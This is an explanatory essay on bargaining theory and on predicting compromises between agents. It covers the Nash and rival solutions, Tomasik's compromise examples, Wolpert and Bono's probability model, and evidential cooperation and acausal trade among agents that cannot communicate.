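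Nash noted that his solution lies at a corner of the frontier and that only one exchange of goods produces it. Because it is at a corner, small differences in bargaining power don't change the deal. Suppose the weighted Nash product raises Bill's gain to the power b and Jack's to the power 1 − b. A move from Nash's solution, (12, 5), towards (14, 4) gives Bill 2 units for each unit that Jack loses. That is a sixth of Bill's gain and a fifth of Jack's, so the move raises the product only if b/6 > (1 − b)/5, or b > 6/11. A move towards (6, 7) takes 3 units from Bill, a quarter of his gain, for each unit that Jack receives. It raises the product only if (1 − b)/5 > b/4, or b < 4/9. The deal is therefore Nash's swap for any b between 4/9 and 6/11.

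The same calculation at the other corners gives the whole picture:

| Bill's bargaining power | Deal |
|---|---|
| Below 18% | Jack also gets at least a chance of the box or the toy |
| 18% to 22% | Jack has the ball and the knife, (6, 7) |
| 22% to 44% | Jack has the ball, and a lottery decides the knife |
| 44% to 55% | Jack has the ball and Bill the knife, (12, 5) |
| 55% to 64% | Bill has the knife, and a lottery decides the ball |
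| 64% to 78% | Bill has the ball and the knife, (14, 4) |
| Above 78% | Bill also gets at least a chance of the whip, bat or hat |

So an observer who knows only that Bill's bargaining power is between 18 and 78 percent can still predict who gets seven of the goods. If the power comes from patience, Jack's discount rate can be anywhere from about a fifth of Bill's to three and a half times Bill's.

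The observer could be wrong about the middle of the range even if the deal is efficient. One man might be able to give the other an ultimatum, or they might insist on equal gains in some other unit. If they measured Jack's utilities in a unit a tenth of the size, the egalitarian deal would be worth about (16.4, 1.6) in the original units, and Bill would keep some of what the table shows Jack getting.

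### When the outline is sharp and when it is nearly empty

Suppose Bill and Jack are dividing a dollar, each values money in proportion to the amount, and both get nothing without a deal. Every division of the whole dollar is then efficient and acceptable to both, so the observer can predict only that they will divide all of it.

The no-deal point can narrow the range of possible deals. Suppose two agents will fight over a resource unless they reach a deal, each has an even chance of winning, and the fight would destroy a fifth of the resource. Each expects 40 percent from fighting, so a deal gives each of them between 40 and 60 percent. If the first agent had an 80 percent chance of winning, it would expect 64 percent and the second agent 16 percent, so a deal would give the first between 64 and 84 percent. In both cases, the width of the range equals the share that the fight would destroy.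 If fighting destroyed nothing, the range would shrink to a single split, and the agents would have no reason to prefer a deal to a fight.

Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* illustrates the last case with an agent that wants only paperclips and an agent that wants only staples. The paperclip agent is twice as likely to win control of all resources. If both agents care only about average quantities, they are indifferent between fighting and a deal that gives two thirds of the resources to paperclips and one third to staples. But suppose somebody invents a staple that can hold paperclips inside it. The staple agent would not fill its staples if it won, so it can now offer to fill them with paperclips in return for a larger share of the resources.

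If the filling produces a quarter as many paperclips as the same resources would have produced directly, the staple maximiser can get at most four ninths of the resources. If the paperclip maximiser gave up any more, it would have fewer paperclips than it expects from fighting. So the share for staples lies between 33 and 44 percent under every bargaining rule that leaves neither agent worse off than it expects to be without a deal.

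The frontier bends more sharply when the agents care about different things. Tomasik imagines one group that mainly needs planets, for their metal, and another that mainly needs stars, for their energy. Suppose all the planets are worth 10 to the first group and 1 to the second, and all the stars the reverse. With an even chance of winning both, each group expects 5.5. If each takes what it mainly needs, both get 10. The frontier has a corner at this deal, where the rate can be anything from 1/10 to 10, so the weighted Nash product is highest there unless one side has less than 1/11 of the bargaining power. If the values were 2 and 1 instead of 10 and 1, the deal would still be the same as long as each side had between one third and two thirds of the power, but the gain would be much smaller.

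A corner can also arise because one agent is easy to satisfy. Tomasik's example is an egoist who only wants one immortal copy of herself. Suppose that 1 percent of the resources would satisfy her completely, that a smaller amount would be worth proportionally less, and that she has a 10 percent chance of winning a fight for all the resources. Her rival expects 90 percent from the fight and could keep 99 percent after giving her all she wants. Maximizing the weighted Nash product gives her the full 1 percent unless her bargaining power is below 1/11.

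Diminishing returns make it harder to predict how the agents will divide the resources, but easier to predict their utilities. Treutlein compares agents whose utility is the square root of the resources spent on their goals with agents whose utility is the logarithm of those resources. Suppose two such agents could fight for a billion units of a resource. Each would have an even chance of winning, the fight would use up no resources, and the loser would get nothing of value.

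| Utility of the resource | Smallest share an agent would accept | Value of half the resource, compared with all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the amount | 50% | 50% |
| Square root of the amount | 25% | 71% |
| Logarithm of the amount | 0.003% | 97% |

With logarithmic utility, both agents prefer almost any division to fighting, so the range is of little use for predicting who gets what. But an agent with a tenth of the resource still gets 89 percent of the utility of having all of it, and one with nine tenths gets more than 99 percent. Treutlein connects this to Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", in which making a deal at all matters far more to everyone than getting a larger share.

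Increasing returns have the opposite effect. Tomasik considers an agent for whom the value of a giant brain grows with the square of its size. Half the matter in the universe would give it only a quarter of the value of all of it, so it prefers a 50% chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half. If fighting would waste resources, the efficient deal between two such agents is a lottery in which the winner takes everything, rather than a split. Knowing whether returns are diminishing or increasing therefore lets us predict whether the agents will divide the resource or hold a lottery for it, even when we can't predict the odds.

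### How much power predicts

In Tomasik's main example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering in them, even if most habitats disappear. Tomasik sets each side's utility at 100 if it wins a struggle for control of the future and 0 if it loses. Their values are not completely opposed, because the ecologists care more about large animals and species diversity than about the number of termites. The welfarists can therefore first remove the animals the ecologists would miss least.

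For illustration, Tomasik supposes that the best the ecologists can get is 100 − w²/100, where w is the welfarists' utility. Raising w from 0 to 10 costs the ecologists 1, while raising it from 60 to 70 costs them 13. Tomasik uses this formula to estimate the Nash solution when the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning. We can extend the calculation to even odds and to other rules:

| Welfarists' and ecologists' utilities | Even odds | Ecologists have an 80% chance |
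|---|---|---|
| No deal | (50, 50) | (20, 80) |
| Welfarists' best deal | (70.7, 50) | (44.7, 80) |
| Ecologists' best deal | (50, 75) | (20, 96) |
| Nash | (60.8, 63.1) | (33.3, 88.9) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (60.8, 63.0) | (33.5, 88.8) |
| Egalitarian | (61.8, 61.8) | (30.6, 90.6) |

The worst deal the welfarists would accept at even odds is better for them than the best deal they could get with a 20 percent chance of winning. Within each column, the three rules differ by at most about 3 points. Knowing the balance of power is therefore much more useful for predicting this compromise than knowing which rule the two sides will follow.

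Tomasik concludes that compromises are necessarily weighted by power, however much we might prefer everyone to have an equal say. This is right if the two sides will fight unless they reach a deal, and each would rather fight than accept less than it expects to get by fighting. In experiments, people have sometimes, for the sake of equality, accepted less than they could have had by walking away. The two sides also often disagree about their odds of winning, and if both are confident, there may be no deal that both would accept.

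### Which changes have a predictable direction?

An observer who can't predict the deal may still predict how it would change. The most reliable prediction is that an agent does at least as well when its own no-deal outcome improves. Suppose Bill would get something worth 4 to him if the talks collapsed, while Jack would still get 0.

| Rule | Bill's gain before | Bill's gain after |
|---|---|---|
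| Nash | 12 | 13 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 11.17 | 12.69 |
| Egalitarian | 6.75 | 9.75 |

Bill gains under all three rules, but the amount varies from 1 to 3. If he could get the 4 only by choosing to walk out, and offers alternated rapidly, he would gain nothing, because he already does better by staying. He would also gain nothing under the utilitarian rule. None of these models predicts a loss. In the experiment where people divided hens, a better no-deal outcome helped, but by much less than the Nash solution implies.

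It is also fairly safe to predict that an agent who comes to care more about one issue will do better on it. If Bill valued the ball at 10 instead of 2, its cut-off would rise to 10, above every rate in the range, so he would keep it under any efficient deal. What he would give up in return depends on the rule. Under the Nash solution, Jack would get a one-in-six chance of keeping the knife, and the deal would be worth about (13, 4.33). Jack would be worse off than at (12, 5), because Bill could no longer give him the ball at little loss to himself.

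If Jack instead came to want everything twice as much, or if a new deal became possible, even who gained from the change could depend on the bargaining rule.

Risk aversion hurts an agent when the talks may break down, but not when the agents merely dislike delay. If two people are dividing a dollar, and the alternative to a deal is a costless gamble for all of it at even odds, the range of deals both would accept is enough to show the direction of the effect. Suppose one person cares only about the average amount, and so won't accept less than 50 cents. The other is more cautious, with a utility equal to the square root of the amount, and will accept 25 cents. The cautious person therefore gets between 25 and 50 cents under any rule that both would accept.

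### Predicting a distribution of deals

The range doesn't show which of the deals inside it are more likely, though some surely are. Wolpert and Bono (2013) argue in *Predicting Behavior in Unstructured Bargaining with a Probability Distribution* that a theory of free bargaining should assign a probability to each possible deal, since people in the same situation reach different deals.

Wolpert and Bono adapt two of Nash's axioms to constrain the probabilities an observer assigns to possible deals. First, if some deals become unavailable, the relative probabilities of the others must not change. Second, measuring an agent's utility in another unit must not change the relative probabilities either. They interpret these axioms as expressing the observer's ignorance. An observer who does not know how removing a deal would affect the bargaining has no reason to revise the odds between the others.

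Together, the axioms imply that if doubling Bill's gain makes a deal twice as likely in one case, it must do so in every case where Jack's gain stays the same. Only power functions have this property, so the probability of a deal must be proportional to the product of the two gains, each raised to a fixed power. Wolpert and Bono prove this under two further conditions: every deal that benefits both agents has some chance of happening, and the probabilities vary smoothly. If the two powers are equal, the most likely pair of gains is the Nash solution.

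We can apply this to the efficient exchanges of whole goods that benefit both Bill and Jack:

| Gains to Bill and Jack | Probability if both powers are 1 | Probability if both powers are 3 |
|---|---|---|
| (16, 2) | 16% | 7% |
| (14, 4) | 27% | 35% |
| (12, 5) | 29% | 43% |
| (6, 7) | 20% | 15% |
| (2, 8) | 8% | 1% |

The Nash solution is the most likely deal in both columns, but its probability is less than 50 percent in each. The chance that the men reach one of the three middle deals, which settle the same seven goods, is 77 percent in the first column and 93 percent in the second. As the powers increase, nearly all the probability moves to the Nash solution.

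If the observer wants to minimise the average squared error, the best guess is the mean of the distribution, which may not be the most likely deal. In the first column the mean is about (11.2, 4.9), and no exchange of whole goods is worth exactly that.

Wolpert and Bono don't assume that the deal will be efficient. Without that assumption, swapping only the book and the pen, for gains of (8, 3), would be 40 percent as likely as Nash's swap if both powers were 1, and 6 percent as likely if both were 3. Allowing such deals seems more realistic than ruling them out, because people often agree on inefficient deals when they negotiate over several issues.

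Wolpert and Bono's method also works when the agents never consider lotteries. For example, they model a pilot and an air traffic controller who must agree on a detour around a storm. Both want to keep clear of the storm, but the pilot also wants a short route and the controller wants to avoid other traffic. The feasible pairs of utilities form several separate pieces, so Nash's proof does not apply, but the power law still gives a probability for every detour. A regulator could use these probabilities to choose which detour to suggest before the two start talking, though Wolpert and Bono describe their model of how a suggestion affects the talks as ad hoc.

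The observer still has to find the powers, because the axioms don't determine them. A more serious problem is that real deals cluster at focal points, which a smooth formula leaves out. Some of the pairs who divided hens chose equal earnings even when this left one farmer worse off than with no deal. Wolpert and Bono suggest giving such deals zero probability. An observer who expected human bargainers would do better to add some probability to equal division and any other deals that stand out.

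### Guessing a compromise without talking

Agents who can't communicate face the same problem as the observer. Treutlein's distant agents are in this situation, since they help with one another's goals without any contact, which is known as evidential cooperation in large worlds. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) argues that to get all the gains from trade, everyone should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of utilities. Each agent therefore has to guess the weights the others will use.

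Bill and Jack could do surprisingly well even if each had to decide which goods to send without communicating. Bill sends the book, whip, ball and bat at any rate between 2 and 4, and Jack sends the pen, toy and knife at any rate between 1 and 3. If Bill guesses 3.8 and Jack guesses 1.2, they still arrive at (12, 5).

Bill and Jack don't have to agree on a principle to reach an efficient outcome. Bill's policy is the same under the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions, which differ only in how likely Jack is to keep the knife. If Bill follows the Nash solution and Jack the egalitarian one, the result is (6.75, 6.75), which is efficient. If they had negotiated by making demands, the same two principles would have led to incompatible demands, but without communication Jack decides who gets the knife because he owns it. A larger disagreement causes some waste. If Bill aimed for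 (14, 4) and kept the ball, while Jack aimed for (6, 7) and kept the knife, they would get (8, 6), when (9, 6) was possible.

Treutlein proves that when the frontier is smooth, any difference between the weights the two agents use wastes something. A small difference wastes little, however. Suppose each agent has one unit of resources, and each agent's utility is the sum of the square roots of the amounts the two agents spend on its goal. With equal weights, each spends half a unit on the other's goal. If each gave its own goal twice the weight of the other's, it would spend only a fifth of a unit on the other's goal, but both would still get 82 percent of the possible gain. If each gave its own goal four times the weight, both would get about half of the possible gain.

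Flat parts of the frontier cause a different problem. Many pairs of policies lead to the same deal there, and the two agents may choose policies from different pairs. At a rate of 1, the whip, the bat and the hat are interchangeable, so Jack needs the book and any two of the three to reach (16, 2). Bill might send only the whip and expect Jack to keep the hat, while Jack sends the hat and expects both the whip and the bat. The result is (18, 0), which is efficient, but Jack gains nothing. Treutlein gives a similar example in which one player ends up worse off than with no deal. He considers the problem unlikely in practice, because the flat parts of the two agents' options would have to line up exactly, and even then a symmetrical choice might stand out.

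People find it much harder to guess a compromise when they have opposing interests. In an experiment that Isoni and colleagues describe, two players saw a board with two valuable discs. Each player secretly claimed one or both discs, and both got nothing if their claims overlapped. In some games, one disc lay near each player, which suggested an obvious division, while in others the positions gave no such hint.

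| Values of the two discs | Share of the money won when each player had a disc nearby | Share won without this hint |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84% | 47% |
| 6 and 5 | 65% | 49% |
| 8 and 3 | 51% | 46% |
| 10 and 1 | 37% | 35% |

The hint almost doubled the winnings when the players didn't care which disc they got, and made almost no difference when one disc was worth ten times the other. In a related game, one player was certain to get more than the other, but neither cared which of the two possible deals they reached. Players coordinated better in this game than when they wanted different deals, so opposing interests disrupt coordination more than inequality does.

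Agents might instead look for what they would have agreed on if they could have talked. Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater call this virtual bargaining. *Hypothetical Bargaining and Equilibrium Refinement in Non-Cooperative Games* (Radzvilas, 2016) describes it as an explanation of how people choose between several equilibria. In an earlier paper, Radzvilas (2016) objects that Misyak and Chater's model needs a unique no-deal point, which a game with several equilibria doesn't have.

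Treutlein also uses imagined bargaining and argues that the Nash solution could be the focal point for agents who can't communicate. An agent can expect distant others to arrive at a solution only if it is simple and they have good reasons to choose it. The Nash solution is simple because it just maximises a product, and it follows both from plausible axioms and from several models of negotiation. Small errors about the feasible set or the no-deal point change it only slightly. Treutlein also found more than ten times as many academic papers when searching for the Nash solution as when searching for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, though he grants that Nash's fame and the fact that his solution came first may explain part of this.

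Treutlein also argues from a case in which two of three agents have identical values. All three must divide one unit of extra utility between the shared goal and the third agent's goal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives half to each goal, as if the first two agents were one. The Nash solution gives two thirds to the shared goal, which seems fairer if each agent counts equally.

The Nash solution also has drawbacks as a focal point. It depends on the no-deal point, and agents who never hold talks have no obvious one. With more than two agents, some may do better by leaving the group. In one of Treutlein's examples, the Nash solution gives three agents 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67, but the first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. Treutlein looked for good axioms and infers that others will find the same ones he did, but he admits that this is a judgement about psychology that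 he has not proved. People who can compare their winnings also tend to equalise them instead of maximising their product, though this may be weak evidence about agents whose values can't be measured on a common scale.

There are many rival ways to set the weights. Stuart Armstrong's series *Acausal trade* considers agents who are unsure whether the others exist at all. They could choose weights behind a veil of ignorance, as if no one yet knew who exists, or they could take their own existence as given and discount the others. Some may also refuse any deal they don't expect to gain from. These approaches lead to different trades, and Armstrong expects agents with different ideas of fairness to trade less. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* describes a single compromise utility function for all participants as the ideal, but turns to simpler rules of thumb in practice.

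How much an agent can expect to gain from a deal depends on whom it expects to be cooperating with. Treutlein's model has many agents of two types. Each type has its own goal, and every agent believes that the others are more likely to be of its own type. The less likely the other type seems, the less help an agent expects from it, and the less reason each type has to spend resources on the other's goal. Armstrong calls this a "double decrease". The table shows how much each agent expects to gain from the Nash solution, compared with everyone pursuing only their own goal. The figures for logarithmic utility are for agents with a billion units of resources each, with the utility of a single unit set at zero.

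| Chance that another agent is of the other type | Gain with square-root utility | Gain with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 9% |

*Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) suggests that an agent's decisions may correlate much more closely with those of agents who share its values than with those of agents who don't. In Treutlein's model, this has the same effect as making the other type less likely. With square-root utility, the agents would then have little to gain from a compromise, even if they all guessed the same weights.
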